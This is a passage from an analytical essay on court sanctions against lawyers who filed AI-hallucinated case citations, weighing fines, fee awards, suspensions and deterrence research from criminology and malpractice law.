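These are chances that an unchecked brief leads to a fine, and many unchecked briefs contain no false citation. Suppose one in ten does. Even if courts caught and fined every one, a $2,500 fine would cost the lawyer an average of $250 per unchecked brief, while skipping the check would save $600. The fine would have to exceed $6,000 before checking became the cheaper choice, and it would have to be higher still because courts don't catch everything. The fine needed would also rise as AI systems improved, because fewer unchecked briefs would contain false citations. If only one in fifty did, the fine would have to exceed $30,000 even with perfect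 detection.

On these assumptions, the usual fines of 2023 to 2025 could not have deterred a lawyer who considered only the money, however watchful the courts were. This is the best argument that penalties were too small, but it depends heavily on the assumed $600 saving from not checking citations. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for checking, and so may save nothing by skipping it. The saving matters more to a lawyer who works for a fixed fee or a share of the damages, or who has more work than time. Confirming only that each case exists takes about a minute per citation and costs $100 for the whole brief, which lowers the break-even chance for a $2,500 fine from 24% to 4%.

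Damage to a lawyer's reputation can cost more than the fine. Suppose a sanctions ruling costs the lawyer $20,000 in lost business on top of the $2,500 fine. The total penalty rises to $22,500, and the break-even chance for the full $600 check falls from 24% to 2.7%. Doubling the fine to $5,000 would lower it only to 2.4%. For such a lawyer, the total penalty was already much larger than the fine, so raising the fine would add little deterrence. Even a ruling that imposes no fine may drive clients away.

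But reputational loss varies from lawyer to lawyer. Ramirez said that his reputation had suffered irreversible harm, whereas Lunsford's most important client stood by him. For a lawyer whose clients don't hear about the ruling, or don't care, the break-even chance stays at 24%. Manasco's notice requirement partly addressed this problem by ensuring that the clients in every pending case would hear about the ruling.

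### Whether the lawyers were calculating

Whether a fine deters a lawyer depends on the lawyer's own estimate of the risk. A lawyer who puts the chance of a fine at one in a thousand would need to face a $600,000 penalty before spending $600 to check citations seemed worthwhile, and a lawyer who believes the chance is zero will not respond to a fine of any size.

Ramirez said he saw no risk because he didn't know that AI could invent cases. Dinsmore took this ignorance as evidence that the lower fines had not been enough. Dinsmore was right in a sense, since Ramirez filed one of the briefs sixteen months after *Mata* and apparently had not learned from it. But if Ramirez had never taken in the news of a $5,000 fine, a $15,000 fine on another lawyer would have helped only if he had learned of it.

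Supporters of heavier penalties can reply that large sums attract attention. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers take notice, and wondered when the problem would get a "poster child". Publicity from a large fine could alert lawyers who had never considered the danger. But a fine doesn't have to be large to make news, since the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* put fake citations on the front page.

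Unlike Ramirez, Cranford and Lunsford did not know that AI was involved, so they could not have weighed the risk of trusting it. But they did choose to let citations go out under their names unchecked, and a severe penalty could make other lawyers stop doing that. Penalties can also influence firms. Within days of Manasco's show-cause order, Butler Snow promised to check every citation before filing. That was two months before she announced the sanctions, so the prospect of punishment and the bad publicity may have been enough to prompt the promise.

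Kachouroff and Reeves come closest to the calculating lawyer. Kachouroff knew his duty under Rule 11, and DeMaster swore that the two of them had worried about the citations before filing. Reeves knew his firm's policy, but he had little to gain by not checking. Checking his five citations at six minutes each would have taken half an hour, worth $150 at the rate assumed above. If a scandal would have cost him even $20,000, checking made financial sense as long as the risk of a scandal was above 0.75%. He either thought the danger was negligible or did not think about it, and he later called his conduct "a serious error in judgment".

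Heavier penalties have not been properly tested either, because courts have continued to impose light ones. In May 2026 a California federal judge imposed a $1,001 sanction and a training course, according to Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026). The same week, a judge in Maine ordered only training and new office procedures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In November a Delaware magistrate judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Even a lawyer who followed the news closely could not have predicted whether a fabricated citation would lead to a training requirement or a $109,700 sanction.

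## How courts have raised the penalties since 2025

The most severe penalties for fabricated citations have become much heavier since 2025, while the typical fine has hardly changed. The increase comes from sanctions other than fines. Judges have ordered lawyers to pay their opponents' legal bills, ended lawsuits in which false citations appeared, and suspended lawyers from practice.

Total sanctions can be a poor guide to what most offenders paid. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that American courts imposed at least $145,000 in sanctions for fake citations in the first quarter of 2026, with $5,000 in January, $250 in February and the rest in March. Two exceptional cases account for $139,700 of the March figure: a $109,700 total in an Oregon lawsuit and a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The tally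 is also incomplete, since the Fifth and Tenth Circuits alone fined lawyers $3,500 in February.

### Fee awards

A fee award grows with the work that a false brief causes, so it can far exceed a fine. The 2025 award in *ByoPlanet* was $85,567.75, and the Oregon case passed that figure in March 2026.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for $12 million and control of the family winery. Her San Diego lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, had no Oregon license, so a Portland lawyer, Tim Murphy, served as local counsel. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that her side filed three briefs over five months with 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the brothers' lawyers pointed these out, Brigandi removed the false material and refiled. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands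 down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500 in December 2025, using an Oregon Court of Appeals formula of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. The brothers' fees and costs added $94,704.38, according to Mealey's' *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). Clarke made Murphy pay 15% of those fees and costs for failing to take a meaningful part in the case, although Murphy told a reporter that he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs. The total is about $110,200, slightly more than the $109,700 that ComplexDiscovery gives.

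Under the Oregon formula, lawyers know in advance what they will be fined for a false citation, but the fine is low. At the rates assumed earlier, checking a citation takes six minutes and costs $30. If 2% of an AI system's citations are false, a lawyer who skips the check risks an average of $10 per citation in fines, even if the court catches every invented case. A lawyer who thought only of money would still not check. In *Couvrette*, the fee award was six times the fine, and an award of that size would make skipping the check more expensive than doing it.

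Fee awards can also reach law firms. In March 2026 a federal judge in Arizona held two lawyers and their firms jointly liable for an opponent's fees over at least 16 fake citations and quotations, according to Law360's *Employment Lawyers, Firms On Hook For Attorney Fees After Fake Citations, Quotes* (2026). The judge let part of the client's employment claim go ahead despite the lawyers' misconduct. A month later an Oregon appeals court offered fees as an alternative to a fine for the first time in that jurisdiction, according to Perez's *Oregon Lawyer Ordered To Pay Attorney Fees For Use Of AI* (2026).

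### Loss of the client's case

Couvrette also lost her lawsuit. Clarke dismissed her claims with prejudice, so she cannot bring them again. Rule 11 bars judges from fining a represented client for the lawyer's baseless legal arguments, as Vaquill AI explains, but Clarke could still end a $12 million claim. He found that Couvrette shared the blame. The brothers had described her as a habitual self-represented litigant who had probably used the AI herself, and neither she nor her lawyers offered evidence to the contrary. She said she would appeal.

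A New York judge went further in February 2026 and ruled against a client because of its lawyer's conduct. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, represented Affable Avenue, one of many companies a toy maker had sued for trademark infringement. In June 2025 he filed a brief with at least 13 nonexistent cases and false quotations from eight real ones. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, then falsely told him that he had already informed the court. MacMull reported the errors himself.

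Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that when she ordered Feldman to explain, he compared himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria and contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. His answer attributed to Castel's *Mata* ruling a quotation that came from a law firm's web article about the case. Failla warned him in July that he had to verify his citations, but in August he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent decision. When she asked at a hearing how a quarter of his cases had turned out to be hallucinations, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

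Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a trial and only the damages remain to be decided. She first considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, how much he had harmed others, whether his conduct formed a pattern, whether he had corrected it, and whether he would do it again, and she gave the pattern particular weight. She also let MacMull apply for his fees, and later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

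Feldman knew about *Mata*, since he discussed it, and a judge had personally warned him, but he still did not open the cases he cited.

A default judgment is an odd way to deter lawyers because most of the cost falls on the client. Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision that holds clients to the acts of the lawyers they choose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client could presumably sue the lawyer for malpractice. That would shift the cost to the lawyer, but only if the lawyer or an insurer can pay.

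### Suspension and referral

The case of Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, shows how little a money judgment can achieve. In 2025 she filed a brief with four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When the federal judge demanded copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases with slightly different names, courts or dates, and only then admitted that she had used AI. The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025, and she agreed to pay $250 a month. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that by March 2026 she had paid nothing. She had also paid nothing toward a $625,000 malpractice judgment that former clients had won over a roofing dispute.

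On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended Wilson indefinitely. The invented cases were only one of several grounds, so her suspension does not show how Ohio would punish four fake citations alone. But unlike a fine, a suspension takes effect even if the lawyer has no money.

A suspension by one court can also lead to suspension from others. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined two California immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. Federal regulations then required the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from the immigration courts, to suspend Sethi immediately as well. He asked for a narrower response, such as a duty to disclose AI use or verify citations, and said that a suspension would hurt his clients. Writing for the Board in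 *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) rejected the request and called the claims of hardship speculative. Sethi therefore lost access to the immigration courts for six months too. A lawyer who earns $200,000 a year from such work would lose about $100,000 in income, or forty times the fine.

Other judges have barred lawyers from appearing in a single district. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides cited cases that AI had invented. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Judge Sharion Aycock took all four lawyers off the case on June 8, 2026. For the two from out of state, she added a two-year ban covering every case in the district.

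Referring a lawyer for discipline is easier for a court because another body decides whether to act. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit imposed a $1,000 fine on Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer pursuing her own discrimination claims against Frontier Airlines, and sent its ruling to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court also fined an unapologetic lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings.

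Courts elsewhere rely more on professional regulators and less on fines. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings or a police investigation, but it referred the lawyers before it to their regulators. After a solicitor gave an Australian family court a list of invented cases, Victoria's regulator barred him in 2025 from running his own practice and required two years of supervised work. A Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer in July 2026 after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. She may be the first Canadian lawyer suspended partly over AI use (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*).

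### Fletcher v. Experian

Fines by American appeals courts varied widely in 2026. The Tenth Circuit imposed $1,000, the Fifth $2,500 and the Sixth $30,000. In a New York appeal, the lawyer had to pay $5,000 for the hallucinations and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

The Fifth Circuit's fine in *Fletcher* was small even though Heather Hersh's brief contained 21 errors. The appeal was over a trial court's order that her colleague Shawn Jaffer and their firm pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees as a sanction, because he had not properly investigated an identity-theft claim before suing. Hersh wrote the reply brief in his defense, and many of her 16 fabricated quotations were about when courts may punish lawyers. One was "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices," which she attributed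 to *Cooter & Gell*, a leading Supreme Court decision on Rule 11. The five other errors included a claim that nobody had formally served a Rule 11 motion, when one of the defendants had.

Jaffer won anyway in January 2026, when the Fifth Circuit threw out the fee award, partly because he had not had enough opportunity to defend his investigation.

The judges accepted that Hersh had not known about the errors until they sent her the show-cause order, about three months after she filed the brief, but her answers made matters worse. She said she had used free online repositories, but the judges could not find her quotations on the free websites she named. She also named Casetext and vLex, which are generative AI products and do not fit that description. The court thought she had probably used AI to write her response to the order as well.

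Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. An earlier Fifth Circuit decision allows courts to only admonish a lawyer for an unintentional first offense if the lawyer has already apologized. But in June 2025 a magistrate judge in Texas had found that Hersh acted recklessly in another case, which Elrod does not describe as involving AI. The judge did not fine her but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. Hersh swore that her firm had discussed diligence and candor, and about three months later she filed the *Fletcher* brief.

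Under the Oregon formula, her 16 fabricated quotations alone would have cost her $16,000. Lower courts in the Fifth Circuit can now use *Fletcher* as a benchmark, and lawyers have begun to propose the amount of their own sanctions. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), decided a few weeks later, a lawyer who professed "extreme remorse" asked the judge for a $1,000 sanction.

### What concealment costs

Sethi and Rounds received a much heavier penalty than Hersh for fewer errors. Their opening brief in an asylum case cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed false quotations to two real ones. Unlicensed law graduates had written the arguments, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases. The government's lawyers did not notice the errors. Rounds found the invented cases while preparing for oral argument, which gave the two men a chance to confess before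 the judges raised them.

Instead Sethi filed a motion that called the citations "typographical errors" and replaced them with the real cases *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, which had similar names but did not support the points in the brief. At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was "possible". After the court threatened discipline, Sethi corrected a brief in another appeal that also cited "Eduardo", but described the invented cases there only as errors.

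In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the judges said they might have been more lenient if the first motion had disclosed the AI use and included an apology. They said the discipline was severe because of the "repeated failure of candor". Besides imposing fines and suspensions, they required the two lawyers to send the order to all their current clients, opponents and judges. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was involved and that the signer has checked the citations.

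A large firm, Buchalter, did much better after filing a brief with two fake citations in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a case in the same Oregon federal court as *Couvrette*. The firm promptly admitted the problem and promised to train its lawyers, and an associate who had used AI for "wordsmithing" took the blame. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that Judge Michael Simon imposed no formal sanction. Clarke issued his order in *Couvrette* exactly one month later.

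| Case | False material | What the lawyers did after discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building v. Peacock* | 2 invented cases | Admitted it promptly and took remedial steps | No formal sanction |
| *Amarsingh v. Frontier* | Several invented cases | Admitted using AI | $1,000 and a referral |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | 16 fabricated quotations, 5 misstatements | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
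| *LNU v. Blanche* | 2 invented cases and 2 false quotations in the opening brief, more errors elsewhere | Blamed typing mistakes and denied using AI | $2,500 each, six-month suspensions and a referral |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | 15 invented cases, 8 fabricated quotations | Refiled without explanation | About $110,200, case dismissed |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable* | 14 invented cases, false quotations from 8 real ones | Gave shifting explanations and filed more false citations | Default judgment, nearly $39,000 in fees |

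The lawyers who concealed the most in these cases had often made more errors to begin with, so the table can't separate the effect of concealment on the penalty from the effect of the number of errors. *Peacock* and *LNU* make the best comparison because the first brief in each case cited two invented decisions. One case ended without a formal sanction and the other in suspension.

Part of the reason is legal. A lawyer can file a false citation through carelessness, but usually knows when an explanation is false. A false explanation breaches a separate duty of honesty to the court, and it can give a judge the evidence of bad faith needed for heavier sanctions. Failla, for example, had to find bad faith before she could punish Feldman on her own initiative. Courts also spend time checking these explanations, as the Fifth Circuit did when it searched several websites for Hersh's summaries.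 A judge also has little reason to expect improvement from a lawyer who won't admit what went wrong.

### Whether harsher penalties encourage lawyers to hide errors

A lawyer who finds an invented case in a brief already on file can report it or hope that nobody notices. For a lawyer who cares only about money, hiding the error pays when

chance of discovery × penalty after concealment < penalty after confession.

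Harsher penalties encourage concealment when the penalty for a confessed error rises by a larger proportion than the penalty for a concealed one. If the penalty is $1,000 for confessing and $10,000 for being caught concealing, concealment is less expensive on average only when the chance of discovery is below 10%. Multiplying both penalties by ten leaves that threshold unchanged. But if courts raise the penalty for a confessed error to $5,000 and leave the other at $10,000, the threshold rises to 50%, and many more lawyers would do better to keep quiet.

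The Ninth Circuit tried to protect that discount when it told lawyers that there is "no upside" to denying AI use. That is true once a judge is asking questions, but less obviously true before anyone has noticed the error, because a lawyer who says nothing may never face a penalty. The court also requires a lawyer who corrects a fabricated citation to tell the judge and the opponent that it was a hallucination and how it got into the brief. Rule 11's safe harbor requires no such explanation from a lawyer who withdraws a paper in time. A lawyer who expects a public rebuke for a full confession may prefer to replace the citation without explaining why.

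Some judges have imposed severe penalties even on lawyers who admitted fault. Reeves admitted to Judge Manasco that he had broken his firm's AI policy, and she still removed him from *Johnson v. Dunn*. In Delaware, by contrast, the magistrate judge who issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in November 2026 spared their local counsel. Law360 reports that the local counsel had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

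There is no good evidence that the heavier penalties have increased concealment. Such evidence would be hard to find in the recorded cases, because successful concealment never produces a ruling. The lawyers who lied to judges also don't seem to have been calculating their odds. MacMull had already given Feldman a list of his false citations, so Feldman's denial had almost no chance of working. Fear and embarrassment explain this kind of lying better, and a larger penalty could make both worse.

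### Whether the heavier penalties have had any effect

If severe sanctions work, punished lawyers should stop filing false citations and other lawyers should become more careful. The evidence on the punished lawyers is thin. Kachouroff and Rajan reoffended after fines for earlier false citations, and Feldman did so after warnings. None of the three had yet faced suspension or a ruling against a client over false citations, so their cases show that milder measures sometimes fail, but not whether tougher ones would have worked. A suspended lawyer may also file no false citations only because the lawyer cannot file anything, which protects the courts but isn't deterrence.

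Repeat offenders are also easier to find than reformed ones. Judges search for a lawyer's earlier violations, as the Fifth Circuit did with Hersh, and reporters find a second offense more newsworthy than a first. Nobody publishes a list of sanctioned lawyers who have since filed clean briefs, so there is no way to calculate a rate of reoffending or compare it between lightly and heavily punished lawyers.

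Oregon is a good place to look for an effect on other lawyers because by March 2026 its courts had published a dollar penalty for each false citation and imposed a record penalty. Judges there continued to see false citations. In April the state's Court of Appeals issued its opinion in *Williams v. Honl* (2026), a case in which it had struck a brief for fabricated quotations and refused a rewritten one because the opponent would have had to answer the appeal again. In June the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition that relied on invented cases. The petitioners blamed a service called LegalAI and acknowledged the burden on the courts. According to the State of Oregon, they filed another document with more fabrications less than twelve hours later. That document cited at least four nonexistent decisions, OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal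 citations* (2026) reports. A link in the same story describes unethical AI use in Oregon filings as rising along with the penalties.

This is evidence against a strong and immediate deterrent effect in Oregon, but it is not conclusive. Some of these papers may predate the *Couvrette* rulings, and nobody has measured how many false citations Oregon lawyers would have filed without those rulings. The petitioners' second filing is stronger evidence because they wrote it in response to an order that threatened sanctions. They had apparently tried to check their citations, partly with Google Scholar, and failed.

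The record in northern Mississippi is no more encouraging. Elrod listed two decisions from December 2025 involving lawyers there who had filed hallucinations, and six months later Aycock had a case in which both sides had filed them. No court appears to have published figures showing that cases fell after a severe order. Aycock's district might be a useful place to look for a deterrent effect in 2027, when her two-year ban will have had enough time to influence new briefs.

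### The objection that severe sanctions are disproportionate

Lawyers facing sanctions have argued that the punishment can exceed the harm. In the Eastern District of Louisiana, a lawyer named Pellegrin asked for a lighter penalty than one imposed on another lawyer in an earlier case. He argued that his brief had only two inaccurate citations, that he had been open about using AI, and that existing law supported his arguments even though the citations did not. He also pointed to his twelve years of practice without discipline and to serious health problems while writing the brief.

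The appeals above lend this argument some support. Jaffer won his appeal despite Hersh's fabricated quotations, and the Ninth Circuit granted the asylum petition that Sethi had supported with invented cases. Both clients had sound enough positions to win, and the false citations mainly wasted the judges' time. A six-month suspension is a severe penalty for wasting time, which may be why the Ninth Circuit took such care to tie it to the lies that followed.

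The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that a bad citation is excused if real cases support the same argument. The judges reasoned that if such cases existed, Sethi should have cited them. They also dismissed his point that the false citations concerned minor issues, because padding a brief with useless authorities only distracts the court. This reasoning is a good basis for finding a violation but a weaker one for imposing a severe penalty, because a fake citation that could have changed the result is surely worse than one that could not.

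Default judgments and dismissals are harder to defend as proportionate. In *Couvrette* the judge found that the client shared responsibility, but Failla based the default against Affable on Feldman's conduct. She wrote that she had carefully considered lesser sanctions but that his persistence ruled them out. A suspension or a large personal fine would have put more of the penalty on Feldman, but it would not have compensated the other parties for the time they spent answering his briefs, which is why she added a fee award.

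Courts say they do not punish the use of AI, in reply to another objection, that public punishment will frighten lawyers away from useful AI. In *LNU* the judges wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules when signing and filing, whichever tool produced the draft, and that the same penalties would apply to errors a person had made up without AI. Elrod accepted that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully, and Failla said she did not oppose it for research and writing.

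That answers the legal point, but a cautious lawyer may still worry that any error in an AI-assisted brief will attract more suspicion than an ordinary mistake. Sethi's firm must now swear in every filing whether it used AI, which could make it seem simpler to avoid the tools. So far there is little sign that lawyers more broadly are doing so. In the Law360 Pulse survey cited earlier, AI use among summer associates kept growing in the year courts imposed their heaviest penalties.

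## The view that punishment is too uncertain and too slow

A suspension or a six-figure fee award can frighten a lawyer only if the lawyer thinks someone will notice the false citation. If most false citations go unnoticed, heavier penalties for the few lawyers courts catch may have little effect on the rest. In *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, Garner compares the pressure on lawyers to a speed camera, which makes drivers careful as long as it keeps catching people. He notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations, so it is hard to know whether the pressure has changed their habits.

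### What studies of crime found

The evidence for putting certainty first comes mostly from criminology. In the eighteenth century, Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one if it is certain to follow. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* narrows the claim and concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

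Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment, three of which found no deterrent effect from harsher punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took on gun crimes by people with felony records and sought much longer sentences than state law provided, but this had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. In a national survey, young men put their chance of being jailed for car theft about five percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they committed less crime.

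The other two studies did find an effect. Under California's three-strikes law, people who risked 25 years or more for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not. In a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the immediate prospect of even a short jail stay strongly motivated people to pay.

Nagin infers that lengthening an already long prison sentence adds little deterrence, while lengthening a short one can matter. His evidence therefore counts less against heavier fines than it first appears to. Judges dealing with false citations have mostly chosen among a warning, $1,000 and $5,000, and raising penalties that low may still deter lawyers. He also points out that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, so a court that caught every false citation but only issued warnings might not change lawyers' behavior much.

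### Whether the findings apply to lawyers

Police often can't identify a burglar, but a lawyer who files a false citation is easy to identify because the lawyer signs the brief and the court keeps it. Anyone can check it later, as 28 lawyers did when they went through 330 filings after the false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Lawyers also have a lot to lose from exposure alone. Nagin thinks informal consequences, such as lost standing and the disapproval of friends and family, help explain why getting caught matters so much, since an arrest can lead to them regardless of what the court does next. A public show-cause order can have the same effect on a lawyer.

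Most crimes are deliberate, but many lawyers who file invented cases have been careless, so medical malpractice is a closer comparison than burglary. A penalty can still give careless people a reason to take precautions. Mello, Frakes and Blumenkranz (2020), in *Malpractice liability and health care quality*, reviewed 37 studies of whether malpractice liability risk is associated with better care. They found no association with avoidable hospitalizations or readmissions.

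*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial on the review, warns that the review pooled subtle changes in state law with other measures of risk, such as claims and insurance premiums, which may have hidden a real effect. It also says that doctors tend to understand the law incompletely and don't respond to actual differences in their legal risk. Lawyers who miss the news of sanctions, as Rafael Ramirez apparently did, may likewise not respond to a higher chance of being caught.

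*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* finds in hospital discharge records that treatment may have improved after states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, though it did not seem to get worse where the law arguably tolerated lower-quality care. If lawyers respond in the same way, telling them clearly what they must check might help even if the odds of a fine stay the same.

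### Where a false citation can escape

Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a series of probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. A false citation likewise has to go through several people before anyone punishes the lawyer who filed it.

The opposing lawyer is the first to see a fabricated citation and may miss it. Government lawyers overlooked the invented cases in Mike Sethi's asylum brief. Prosecutors also missed three in *United States v. Cohen*, where Michael Cohen's lawyer was asking a judge to end his court supervision early. According to *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (Gunder, 2024), a new lawyer for Cohen flagged the problem in a footnote to a letter. An opponent who notices a fabrication can also settle the matter privately, and the judge may never hear of it.

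Some judges have citations checked, while others accept what they receive. Judge Guido Calabresi of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, told Garner that his clerks check the citations in every brief before he reads the arguments. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia divorce case, the trial judge issued an order containing two fake cases that the husband's lawyer had put in it. The order denied the wife's request to reopen the divorce, in which she argued that her husband had wrongly notified her of it by publication. If she had not appealed, the order would have stood, and perhaps nobody would have discovered the fakes.

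A judge who spots a fake citation may also decide not to punish the lawyer. In *Ex parte Lee* (2023), a Texas appeals court found that a petition cited nonexistent cases and suspected AI use, but chose not to issue a show-cause order or report the lawyer to the state bar. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2025), a California federal court identified three nonexistent citations and only warned the lawyer. Warnings also outnumbered fines in Ruohonen's search of the Charlotin database. Even a lawyer who is fined may never pay, as when Arleesha Wilson paid none of the $7,500 she was fined.

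The chance of punishment falls at each stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone notices half of all false citations, half of those come before a judge, and judges punish 60% of the lawyers responsible. The overall chance of punishment is then 15%. Raising any one of the three figures by half would bring it to 22.5%.

The three changes would probably not deter equally, however. Better detection should deter more than stricter treatment of lawyers already caught, because being exposed by an opponent causes some embarrassment even if the judge imposes no sanction. Detection could get worse if, as Garner expects, the errors that survive are mostly real cases cited for more than they held and quotations trimmed to change their meaning.

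### How long punishment takes

Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters to deterrence. Tyler ranks it second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity, while Nagin considers its effect ambiguous. The direct benefit to a lawyer of paying a fine later is very small. At 5% interest, a lawyer who owes $5,000 in a year could cover it by setting aside about $4,760 today.

Delay gives a lawyer time to file more bad papers. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), an Oklahoma case described by Rodriguez, a lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and did not check the citations afterwards. By the time the court imposed sanctions, his side had filed eleven papers with 28 false or misleading citations. The court fined three lawyers a total of $6,000 and ordered payment of $23,495.90 for the other side's fees and costs. An objection to the first paper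 might have prevented some of the other ten.

Sanctions can take many months. In *Doiban*, the Oregon liquor commission case, the ruling came eleven months after the state's objection. Ohio suspended Wilson thirteen months after a federal judge had fined her. But a lawyer often learns of the error long before any penalty, as in *Mata*, where Avianca's lawyers objected within two weeks. A lawyer who honestly didn't know that AI invents cases learns it from the objection, and a quicker fine would add little. Early notice does less for a lawyer like Steven Feldman, who heard promptly from an opponent and then from the judge, and still filed another fake case.

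### The dispute over bad faith

When a judge does want to punish a lawyer, the law may require proof of more than carelessness. The committee that drafted the 1993 version of Rule 11 wrote that judges would ordinarily issue show-cause orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Appeals courts disagree about what that phrase means.

The Second Circuit took the strictest position in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003). Lawyers in a trademark dispute had let a client swear to a claim that other evidence strongly discredited. The trial judge sanctioned them on the court's own initiative, but the Second Circuit reversed because the judge had not found subjective bad faith. The majority reasoned that a lawyer facing a show-cause order has no safe harbor in which to withdraw the paper, so under a lower standard lawyers might hold back legitimate papers for fear that a judge would later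 call them unreasonable. Judge Underhill, dissenting, read the committee's remark as a prediction about which cases judges would pursue, and pointed out that the drafters had abandoned the bad-faith test in 1983.

*Cohen* shows how a careless lawyer can avoid sanctions under the test. Cohen had found the three cases with Google's Bard, which he took for a "super-charged search engine", and passed them to his lawyer, David Schwartz. Schwartz assumed that another lawyer whose reputation he trusted had found them, and did not check them. Judge Jesse Furman called the mistake embarrassing and perhaps grossly negligent, but found no bad faith and imposed no sanction.

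Gunder predicted in 2024 that most lawyers would escape this way. She argued that lawyers who trust an unfamiliar tool are negligent, and that negligence is not like contempt. She thought Judge Castel had punished the *Mata* lawyers mainly for the cover-up, though he also found that Peter LoDuca had acted in bad faith by making no inquiry.

Later rulings contradicted her prediction. Rodriguez collected 50 federal rulings from June 2023 to November 2025 on whether to punish lawyers under Rule 11 for hallucinated material. The court had raised the issue itself in all 50. Forty-three ended in Rule 11 sanctions, two in sanctions under other powers and five in no sanctions. The table sorts his cases by the standard he attributes to each appeals court.

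| Standard when the judge starts the proceeding | Rulings | Rulings with a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Bad faith (Second Circuit) | 8 | 6 |
| Akin to contempt (Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits) | 18 | 16 |
| Other circuits, mostly ordinary reasonableness | 24 | 23 |

Lawyers avoided sanctions slightly more often under the stricter tests, but there were too few cases to conclude much from the difference. Gunder reads the precedents differently and thinks every circuit except the Second uses the contempt standard. On her reading, that standard applied to 42 rulings, and judges imposed sanctions in 39 of them.

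Judges imposed sanctions in four of the seven rulings up to the end of 2024 and in 41 of the 43 from 2025. They may have come to see a complete failure to check as worse than negligence, since lawyers could less easily plead ignorance after two years of publicity.

The overall rate of 90% is far higher than the chance of being punished for citing a fake case, because Rodriguez counted only cases in which a court had considered sanctions and left out those that ended in a warning. His figures suggest that punishment is close to certain once a judge considers sanctions, and that most of the uncertainty lies in the earlier steps.

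### The 21-day withdrawal period

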